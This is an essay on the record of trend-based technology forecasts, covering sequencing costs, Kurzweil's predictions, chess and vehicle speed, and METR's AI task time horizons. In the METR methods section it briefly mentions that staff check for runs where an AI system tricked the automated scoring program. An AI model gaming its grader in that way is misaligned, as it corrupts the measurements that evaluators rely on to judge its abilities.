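NHGRI's figure was below $1,000 by August 2019. The forecast made at the end of the first phase was therefore about nine years too late, the second nearly seven years too early, and the third four years too late.

The halving time in the first phase was almost the same as the 19 months that Kurzweil calculated for 1990 to 2004, so a forecaster in 2007 had about 17 years of fairly consistent history to rely on. The centres then replaced their machines, which used the same basic chemistry as the genome project, with next-generation (or second-generation) sequencers that read millions of short fragments at the same time. In the year to October 2008, the cost fell by a factor of about 20.

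Many people then extrapolated from the steep phase:

- In 2010 The Economist, as quoted by Discover, put the price of a genome at about $10,000 and reported that Pacific Biosciences, a Californian company, expected to bring it below $1,000 in three years. The company began delivering machines that could do so in 2023.
- In October 2010, according to Physics Today's *IPF 2010* (2010), Suzanne Wakelin of the sequencing company Illumina predicted the $1,000 genome within the next couple of years. The article's writer estimated that costs were falling tenfold each year. From NHGRI's latest figure of just under $40,000, that rate would have led to $1,000 in the spring of 2012.
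- Mishra (2012), in *The Genome Question*, wrote in January of that year that the cost per base was halving about every five months and would probably continue to do so for the near future. He had the rate right, but the fall had already stopped. NHGRI's cost was $7,743 in October 2011 and $7,666 three months later.

Had costs kept halving every five months, a human genome would have cost one dollar by early 2017.

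The plateau in sequencing costs was temporary. In April 2015, after three years of slow change, a forecaster could have fitted a curve that levelled off and put the lowest possible price at around $4,000. Six months later the cost was $1,245, probably because the centres had started using a new generation of Illumina machines. Illumina had few serious competitors in those years, which may also explain why prices fell so slowly between new models.

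The $1,000 genome began as a goal rather than an extrapolation. In 2004 NHGRI started funding new sequencing methods to reach that price in about ten years. At the rate costs had fallen since 2001, it would have taken until about 2023. In January 2014 Illumina announced that its newest system could sequence a genome for $1,000. That figure covered chemicals, sample preparation and wear on the machines, for customers who bought a set of ten for at least $10 million and kept them busy. NHGRI's average cost that year was still between $4,000 and $6,000. The goal was therefore met on time by Illumina's figure, but about five years late by NHGRI's average.

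In 2022 Illumina announced machines that would sequence a genome for about $200, and in February 2025 a competitor, Ultima Genomics, advertised an $80 genome. Extending the slow trend of 2015 to 2022 gives a date of about 2035 for the $100 genome. The advertised prices mainly cover chemicals and other supplies, so they aren't directly comparable with NHGRI's costs, but they suggest that this date will also prove several years too late.

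From September 2001 to May 2022, the cost halved every 14 months on average, but none of the phases matched that rate. The average would also have been little help to a hospital waiting for useful results. In 2011, when costs were falling as fast as they ever have, NHGRI told readers to look "beyond 2020" for noticeable improvements in healthcare.

### Is there a general law?

Kurzweil's critics agree that computing has improved enormously, but they dispute that this record, or any other, is evidence of a law that will continue to hold.

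Tuomi mainly objects that people choose data to suit Moore's law. To chart the trend, you have to assign each chip to a year. Manufacturers first sold 16-kilobit memory chips in 1976, but shipments peaked around 1983, and if you can move each point by up to seven years, it is easy to produce a straight line. The popular version of the law, with a doubling every 18 months, fits the record badly. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, an average of one doubling every two years. At 18 months per doubling, Intel would have reached 42 million in 1992. Part of the growth also came from a change in what was counted, because most of the Pentium 4's transistors were cache memory, which manufacturers had previously put on separate chips.

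In 2003 Tuomi extended his criticism to Kurzweil in *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change*. Kurzweil defended exponential growth in his reply, *Exponential Growth an Illusion?* The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already made a similar criticism, asking whether Kurzweil was selecting points that fitted his curves. Kurzweil answered that the trends became clearer as he added more points, and asked whether Lanier really thought that some calculating device from 1901 offered better value than one from 2001.

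To predict a date, a forecaster needs to know a trend's doubling time as well as its direction. On Tuomi's figures for Intel, the doubling time more than doubled in under 30 years.

In 2011, Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that progress in understanding something slows as researchers learn more about it, an effect they called the "complexity brake". The brain was their main example. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding its neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more", since each closer look reveals more variation. They concluded that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' summary of their argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, there are three ways to get the software for such AI: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build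 something equivalent from scratch.

Allen and Greaves said that laws such as Kurzweil's "work until they don't". In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) replied that this was true of single methods but not of the longer trend. He also argued that the brain can't be as complicated as they thought, because its design has to fit in the genome, which he estimated at about 50 million bytes after compression.

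That last argument is weak. A short recipe can produce something very hard to understand, and researchers have had the full text of the genome since 2003 without learning from it how a brain works. But the complexity brake doesn't prove that progress must slow down either. Bloom and colleagues found a very similar effect in chips, where each advance took more research than the one before, and the industry kept up its pace for four decades by doing more research. Since 2011, most progress in AI has also come from building and training systems from scratch, which doesn't require understanding the brain in detail.

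Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with logistic curves, objects that nothing in nature follows an exponential forever, so what looks like one must be the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil had used Modis's list of milestones in the history of life and technology as evidence that change is accelerating. Modis argued that a logistic curve fits the list about as well, and that the world is near the curve's midpoint, after which major changes will become less frequent.

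Kurzweil answers that a ceiling exists but is too high to matter this century. He bases this on physical estimates of how much computation a kilogram of matter could perform, which is vastly more than any existing computer can do. He and Modis disagree about C, the ceiling, which early data can't reveal. Kurzweil has an independent estimate of it for computing, although a physical limit doesn't show whether people will find, or pay for, the methods needed to approach it. Modis has to estimate his ceiling from the curve itself. His milestones also have no natural unit, so whoever compiles the list has to decide how much the invention of writing counts compared with the internet.

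### When a trend is too slow

Most of these critics warn that extrapolation predicts too much progress, but it can also predict too little. In a study published in 2020, the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in nearly 40 technological trends and measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. It found ten events that clearly put some metric more than a century ahead of its trend.

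The first nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, and the telegraph cable of 1858 cut the time needed to send a message across the Atlantic from days to minutes or hours. Both were new methods that started far above the level the old methods had reached, so extrapolating from the old methods would not have predicted them.

The researchers deliberately looked for trends in which somebody suspected a jump, so finding ten events in about 40 trends doesn't mean that a quarter of all trends will jump. A jump equal to a century of progress at the earlier rate can also be less dramatic than it sounds. The George Washington Bridge is on the list because its main span, completed in 1931, was nearly twice as long as the previous record. That amounted to a century of progress only because record spans had been growing slowly.

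A large improvement on a fast trend can amount to fewer years of progress than a much smaller improvement on a slow one. Between October 2007 and October 2011, the cost of sequencing a genome fell by a factor of more than 900. At the earlier rate, that fall would have taken 16 years instead of four, so sequencing was 12 years ahead of its old trend. By May 2022, after a decade of mostly slower progress, its lead had shrunk to a little under eight years.

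## How have dated predictions drawn from trends turned out?

Dated predictions drawn from trends have done fairly well when the quantity being tracked almost defines the milestone, and much worse when it is only one of several things the milestone requires. Kurzweil counts 86% of his predictions for 2009 as correct, but independent volunteers rated only 30% to 42% of them true or weakly true, and 24% of his predictions for 2019.

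A dated prediction usually combines two claims. The first is that an index, the measured quantity the forecaster extrapolates, will reach a certain level by a certain date. The second is that a milestone will follow when it does. Hindcasts of technology costs test only the first claim.

Even forecasts of an index alone have a mixed record. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an investigation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists old forecasts precise enough to check. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 was about 3% too high. In 1967 forecasters expected the installed power of the European Economic Community to grow a hundredfold between 1970 and 2000, to 370,000 megawatts, doubling every four and a half years. They must have meant nuclear power. In 2000 the Community's six original members had about a quarter of that nuclear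 capacity.

A trend can also continue without producing the predicted milestone. Lanier (2000) recalls in *Postscript Re* that in 1966 Time magazine predicted automation would free Americans from having to work by 2000. He writes that productivity kept rising exponentially, but Americans still had jobs. His possible explanations include a more unequal distribution of wealth and a work ethic entrenched in law and habit, neither of which productivity figures measure.

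### A chess champion beaten on time

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil says he predicted in the 1980s that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997.

Kurzweil later explained that he had extrapolated chess ratings. Under the Elo system, each player has a number, and the difference d between two players' numbers gives the stronger one's expected share of the points:

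**expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))**

Two chess players with the same rating can each expect to score 50%, and a player 200 points ahead can expect 76%. By Kurzweil's account, computers were gaining about 45 points a year while the best humans hardly improved, so their ratings would meet in 1998. The rating was an excellent index for this milestone, since a computer with the champion's rating has by definition an even chance against him. An error of 100 points would have moved the predicted date by only a little over two years.

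The rating rose steadily because faster computers can look further ahead. With the usual shortcuts, searching one half-move (a move by one side) deeper means examining about six times as many positions, which requires 2.6 doublings of speed. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, had his chess machine Belle play against itself at different depths. Each extra half-move was worth roughly 200 points, though the gain shrank at greater depths. That is about 77 points per doubling. A computer that doubled in speed every 18 months to two years would therefore gain about 40 to 50 points a year, which is how an exponential trend in speed became a linear trend in playing strength.

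Kurzweil was partly lucky to get the year nearly right. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch by only 3½–2½, after IBM had made it faster and grandmasters had helped improve how it evaluated positions. Still, Kurzweil's prediction was far more accurate than that of the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. Simon, who had no long record of ratings to extrapolate, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years.

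The same growth in computer speed did not help predict when programs would beat the best players at Go, a board game with far more possible moves than chess. In 1997 Go programs were still losing to ordinary club players, and an astrophysicist who played the game told The New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years to beat the best humans. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 19 years later, in 2016, but programmers first had to find different methods of searching and of judging positions. If the relationship between speed and strength in chess had held for Go, programs would have improved steadily, but they did not.

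### Computers with the power of a brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to predict when machines would reach human level from the growth of computing power. Engineers knew roughly how much computation a machine needed to detect edges and motion as the retina does, and he scaled that figure up to the whole brain. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that this would require 10 trillion operations per second. At the existing rate of improvement, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

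Hardware met both of Moravec's predictions early. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer for $5.2 million that performed 10.3 trillion calculations per second. In 2020 Microsoft began selling a $499 games console whose graphics chip could perform 12 trillion per second. Calculations on a graphics chip are less flexible than the operations Moravec had in mind, but the console went on sale a decade before the date he predicted.

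Neither machine behaved like a person. Virginia Tech's researchers used theirs for scientific simulations. As late as 2010, a robot programmed at the University of California, Berkeley, took about 25 minutes to fold a towel.

In the late 1990s, Moravec argued that AI performance tends to improve as researchers get faster computers, though he did not think fast hardware would be enough by itself. He expected robots with human intellectual abilities by about 2040. That prediction can't be checked yet, but in 1999 he also predicted that by 2010 there would be mobile robots with roughly the abilities of a lizard, able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Desktop computers in 2010 had more than enough power for this by his estimates, but the robots in people's homes could vacuum and could not do the other chores.

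Moravec was right that computing power would matter. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander describes a later forecast of the same kind, in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra combined five guesses at the computation that human-level AI would need. Alexander finds that AI's progress since 2020 has come from more computing power. This supports Moravec's general idea more than his figure of 10 trillion operations per second, which supercomputers had passed many years earlier.

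Kurzweil set a higher level and expected faster growth, and in his case computing power per dollar itself fell short of the projection. In 2005 he projected that $1,000 would buy about 10^16 calculations per second in 2023. According to Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), Kurzweil's own later data show about a hundredth of that. A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, so even if computing power per dollar now doubled every year, it would reach his level more than six years late.

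### The speed of vehicles

For a while, extrapolating the trend in vehicle speed seemed to work unusually well. Damien Broderick writes in *The Spike* that in 1953, researchers at the US Air Force's Office of Scientific Research plotted the top speeds of vehicles. If the curve continued, a vehicle would reach orbital speed within about four years, and one could travel to the Moon soon afterwards. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969.

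In 1961 the engineer and science fiction writer G. Harry Stine extended such curves in the magazine *Analog*. Broderick reports that on Stine's speed curve, crewed vehicles would approach unlimited speed by 1982.

A plain exponential can't have produced either forecast. The Wright brothers flew at an airspeed of about 50 kilometres per hour in 1903, and Chuck Yeager reached about 2,650 in a rocket plane in December 1953, so speed doubled every 8.7 years. At that rate, a person would have reached orbital speed, 28,000 kilometres per hour, in about 1983, but Yuri Gagarin reached it in 1961. To get a date in the 1950s, the Air Force researchers must have drawn a curve that bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale, or included uncrewed rockets, which were already much faster than planes.

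Growth then stopped. The crew of Apollo 10 reached almost 40,000 kilometres per hour on their way back from the Moon in 1969, and nobody travelled significantly faster in the next half-century. If speed had kept doubling about every 6.8 years, its average rate from 1903 to 1969, people would be travelling at about 13 million kilometres per hour by 2026, more than 1% of the speed of light.

The main obstacle appears in the equation for a rocket's speed. If v is the speed the rocket gains and u is the speed of its exhaust, then

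**mass with fuel / mass without fuel = e^(v/u)**

The best chemical rockets have an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. To gain 11 kilometres per second, roughly Apollo's top speed, such a rocket must weigh 12 times as much with fuel as without. To gain 22, it must weigh about 150 times as much, and to gain 44, about 22,000 times. Each doubling of speed squares the ratio, so no budget could keep paying for the fuel needed to sustain exponential growth in speed. NASA's budget was shrinking anyway, from a peak of over 4% of federal spending in 1966 to below 1% by 1975.

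In this case, the link between the index and the milestone was sound, because a satellite stays in orbit only if it moves fast enough. The forecast failed because the index stopped growing. Lanier illustrates how selected points can produce a trend. He notes that a pessimist could start with Sputnik and Apollo, continue through the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions of the 1990s, and conclude that space exploration was winding down.

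### The genome and the medicine expected from it

When researchers announced the draft of the human genome in June 2000, President Bill Clinton said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. The following year, the geneticists Francis Collins and Victor McKusick wrote in the medical journal *JAMA* that they expected predictive genetic tests for as many as a dozen common conditions by 2010, and drugs designed from genetic knowledge for diabetes, high blood pressure and other common disorders by 2020.

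The finished sequence arrived in 2003, but most of the predicted medical advances did not come on schedule. In 2010 Nicholas Wade of The New York Times, quoted in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, wrote that after a decade of searching, geneticists had little idea where the causes of common diseases lay. Companies were selling genetic tests for many common conditions by then, which arguably fulfils the first prediction, but most of these tests were of little use for estimating a customer's own risk of illness. That risk usually depends on hundreds or thousands of genetic variants with small effects, as well as on how people live.

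Genomic medicine has delivered more since then:

- **Prenatal tests.** Since 2011, doctors have been able to screen for Down's syndrome by sequencing fragments of DNA in the mother's blood.
- **Rare diseases.** In a British pilot study published in 2021, whole-genome sequencing gave a diagnosis to about a quarter of patients whose rare disease had gone unexplained.
- **Cholesterol.** Researchers linked a gene called PCSK9 to high cholesterol in 2003, and regulators approved drugs that block its protein in 2015.
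- **Sickle cell disease.** In 2023 Britain and the United States approved a treatment that edits patients' blood stem cells. Scientists had known the mutation behind the disease since the 1950s, but they found the stretch of DNA that the treatment edits through genome-wide studies after 2003.
- **Personal treatments.** In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug made for his own mutation.

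A 2024 analysis in *Nature* found that drugs with genetic evidence for their targets are 2.6 times as likely to succeed in development as those without it. The benefits of genomics are substantial, but they mostly concern rare diseases, single genes and diagnosis. The important new diabetes drugs came from hormone research that began before the genome project.

Cheaper sequencing sped up only the first step. After finding a gene, researchers still had to learn what it does, make a drug that acts on it and test the drug on patients for years. The PCSK9 drugs took 12 years from gene to approval, during which sequencing became thousands of times cheaper. The price of a genome fell below $1,000, but that price is little help in predicting how long a clinical trial will take.

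In 2001 Kurzweil made a much bolder forecast from the same advances. He wrote that life expectancy was rising by "almost a half a year every year" and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year, so people's remaining lifespan would stop shrinking. Dan Luu, a software engineer who has graded futurists' predictions on his blog, puts the actual rise at the time at 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. The acceleration Kurzweil expected did not happen, and by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029.

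### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil has made enough dated predictions for others to check his overall record. They have mostly scored his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which he predicted what 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 would be like.

Ray Kurzweil has scored his own predictions for 2009 at least twice. Early in 2010, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), he counted 108 predictions and rated 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", or 94% in total. By October he had counted 147 from the same book and rated 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, or 86%. He rated 17 others partially correct and three wrong.

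Kurzweil calls a prediction "essentially correct" if it came true, or would come true, a few years late. He defends this by saying that his predictions were for decades, not single years. He also reads his own wording generously. He had written that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counts this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and wore music players as pins.

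Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, ran a more independent test, reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers through the online forum LessWrong and a futurology forum on Reddit. Each volunteer received the statements in random order and rated as many as they were willing to on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong told them to allow the predictions two extra years to come true, to give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt, and not to mark a prediction down for being obvious. The nine volunteers produced 531 ratings. A second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, worked separately and rated the predictions more harshly.

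In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 52% of the ratings were "false", the lowest score.

| Scorer | Predictions scored | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
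| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |

For the volunteers, "right" combines "true" and "weakly true", and "wrong" combines "false" and "weakly false". Their percentages are shares of ratings, not of predictions. Most of the remaining ratings were "cannot decide". Kurzweil's remaining 12% were predictions he rated partially correct.

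Part of the drop between 2009 and 2019 may come from the scoring, since the volunteers did not allow two extra years for 2019. Letters from Prometheus reports that many of the 2009 predictions that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020, which suggests that Kurzweil often predicted the right developments too early. Overestimating the speed of progress makes longer forecasts miss by more years, so this would also help explain the drop. Other predictions were further off. Kurzweil did especially badly on virtual reality, which he expected to include fully convincing touch by 2019.

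Luu gives Kurzweil a far lower score, 7%, for the predictions listed on Wikipedia. Luu blames Kurzweil's habit of assuming exponential or faster growth in nearly every field, including fields where growth was slower or about to end. The score isn't directly comparable with Armstrong's, because Luu graded a different list by his own rules.

The score can also change with how an assessor divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's method counts this as two predictions, one false and one true, but an assessor who treated it as one would probably mark it false. Many of the statements also depend on the same growth in computing, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The 172 statements therefore provide much less evidence than 172 independent tests would.

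An accuracy percentage also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, which Caplan earned by betting mostly against other people's bold claims. Kurzweil's admirers often praise his 1990 prediction that people would use computers to reach libraries and information services around the world, but IEEE Spectrum points out that the French were already using almost three million terminals in 1987 to look up phone numbers and talk to strangers. Armstrong concludes that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. That seems fair, since many of Kurzweil's predictions were specific enough that guesses would have been right less than 30% of the time.

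### Studies of many forecasters

Three retrospective studies have scored larger groups of technology forecasts, with accuracy ranging from 14% to 76%. The forecasters mostly relied on judgement rather than fitted exponentials, so these studies are better evidence about dated predictions in general than about trend extrapolation.

In a 1967 book, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called 100 innovations "very likely" by 2000. Albright (2002) scored these forecasts in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*. Eight judges rated each one on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a remarkable success, 2 a good prediction that had come true, and 3 something that might still happen. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use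 of computers, and some of their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50%. Albright suggests that the growing power and falling cost of these technologies were already apparent in 1967 and made accurate forecasts possible. This explanation is plausible and favourable to Kurzweil, but Albright did not test it against alternatives, such as greater demand for uses of computers than for hibernation.

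The scoring had weaknesses too. Many forecasts were ambiguous, and the judges differed greatly in how many they accepted. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same innovations, so we can't tell how hard the forecasts were. Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. If they meant that nearly all would happen by 2000, as Muehlhauser thinks, they were extremely overconfident.

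Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a higher success rate. They took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to rate their accuracy from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Each forecast received four to ten ratings. A forecast counted as fully true only if the technology was for sale, in at least experimental use, or built and qualified through tests, anywhere in the world.

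The average score was 0.76. It was 0.87 for technologies that mainly collect, process or disrupt information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright found the same pattern in a different period and with different judges. Kott and Perconti say the reasons are "far from obvious".

They counted a prediction for 2020 as a success even if the technology arrived in 2005, so the score measures whether a technology existed by the deadline, not how accurately the forecast dated it. They also removed conditions such as "if research succeeds", left out vague forecasts, and themselves settled disagreements between the assessors. They did not count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict. They both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, which uses such forecasts to plan research.

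*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) is the most useful of the three studies for judging the accuracy of dates. Its sample consisted of forecasts from government documents and other sources that named an event and when it would happen. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes what appears to be the longer report behind the article, for which the researchers checked outcomes against 2,016 documents.

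In their scoring, as Kott and Perconti describe it, a forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted year. A ten-year forecast could therefore be off by up to three years, and a 20-year forecast by up to six. About 38% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more, even though longer forecasts were allowed larger errors.

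Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts made by quantitative methods, which include trend extrapolation, were the most accurate about dates, while forecasts based on expert opinion were the most likely to come true eventually. The study was observational, though, and people choose quantitative methods mainly for technologies with a measurable record, which are probably easier to forecast.

Forecasts from a steady trend should be right more than 38% of the time. If the date of a cost milestone ten years away has a standard error of two and a half to four years, depending on autocorrelation, 55% to 75% of such forecasts should fall within three years of the actual date. The forecasts that Fye and colleagues scored also involved trends that stopped, events that no index measured, and events that never happened.

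Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much about long-range forecasting from the three studies, because the forecasters rarely stated their confidence and there was no simple method to compare their forecasts with. For exponential trends, the obvious comparison would be to extend the relevant index at its past growth rate, then record separately whether it reached the projected level and whether the milestone followed.

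## Is AI progress following an exponential trend?

The best-known measure of AI progress is the length of software task that leading AI systems can complete. It grew roughly exponentially from 2019 until at least the spring of 2026, and faster from 2024 on than before. Most of the test tasks are now too easy for the newest systems, so the measure can no longer show clearly whether growth is continuing at the same rate. It is also unclear whether each doubling of task length is the same amount of progress. The same progress is close to a straight line on another widely used scale.

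### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's chart plots each leading system's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, against its release date. METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It gets from single tasks to a doubling time in five steps:

1. **Collect tasks.** The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people seconds and the longest about 30 hours, and a program can score the results automatically.
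2. **Time people doing them.** METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to work as fast as they can, usually with about four attempts per task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which averages their logarithms, so one hour and four hours give two hours. For 29% of the tasks there are no valid timings, and METR uses an expert's figure instead.
3. **Run the AI system.** METR gives the system software tools and runs it six times on each task, compared with about eight in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Staff then check for runs in which the system tricked the scoring program.
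4. **Fit a success curve.** The curve gives the system's chance of success for any human time, and the horizon is the time at which that chance is 50%.
5. **Fit a trend.** METR plots the logarithms of the horizons against release dates and draws the best straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

If t is the time a task takes people and h is the system's horizon, the curve in step 4 is:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))**

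When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A system has an 80% chance of success on tasks that are 1.39/β doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, so if β is 0.69, its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to the chart in May 2026, has an 80% horizon of about 4 hours and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours.

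The horizon measures how difficult a task a system can manage. People often mistake it for how long the system can work on its own, but systems usually finish tasks much faster than people do. A system also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

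### Three windows, three doubling times

The first five rows of this table come from METR (2026), the January announcement of Time Horizon 1.1. The last two are later measurements.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
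| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted coefficients small. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures for the newest models are a little high. At the fastest growth rate in the January data, a 20% difference equals about a month's progress.

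The doubling time depends heavily on where the fit begins:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

If the growth rate had been constant, all three windows would give about the same answer. The 95% interval for the whole period, calculated with the older tasks, is 162 to 223 days, while the interval since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, so they don't quite overlap. Either growth has been speeding up gradually or there was a break around 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. A forecaster who expects another break, in either direction, can't use the fit to choose among the three rates.

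The measured trend also depends on METR's choice of tasks. When METR moved to the larger task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, because early models' horizons came out shorter (GPT-4's fell by 35%) and recent models' came out longer (GPT-5's rose by 55%).

The slowest rate can be tested over a short period, because METR published a doubling time of about seven months in March 2025. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of one hour, doubling every 196 days gives 3.4 hours for February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours that month, and even the low end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above that prediction. Doubling every 131 days gives 6.2 hours, and doubling every 89 days gives almost 15. Both are inside the interval, but this is a less fair test because METR calculated those rates partly from models released in 2025.

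Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, underestimated the growth in time horizons even after allowing for some acceleration. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours (her median), with a 20th percentile of 15 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by May it had measured a model at 16 hours or more. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally because METR has so few long tasks.

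Errors in the human timings seem to affect the estimated time horizons more than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed attempts, small samples and tasks that no person completed. Counting people's failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that changes all horizons by the same proportion does not affect the doubling time. However, the doubling time could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the times for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

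### Where the measurements run out

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and as of January METR had timed people on just five of those. When a system succeeds at nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Extending the range by timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, and some of those attempts would fail.

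METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Results were worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

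The trend has the best support for tasks that a program can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. It found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and the data for many areas were less reliable than METR's own.

### Has the curve already started to flatten?

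As with any exponential trend, the chart doesn't rule out a levelling-off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a levelling-off at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

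This comparison gives the logistic curve a strong advantage. The logistic has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, and Ge and colleagues fitted their curves by minimising errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. A 20% error is about 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the data, and about one minute for GPT-4, so the first counts roughly 1,000 times as much once squared. A handful of models from 2025 therefore determine nearly the whole fit, and their horizons are the least certain. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so an average error of 5 minutes instead of 18 means very little.

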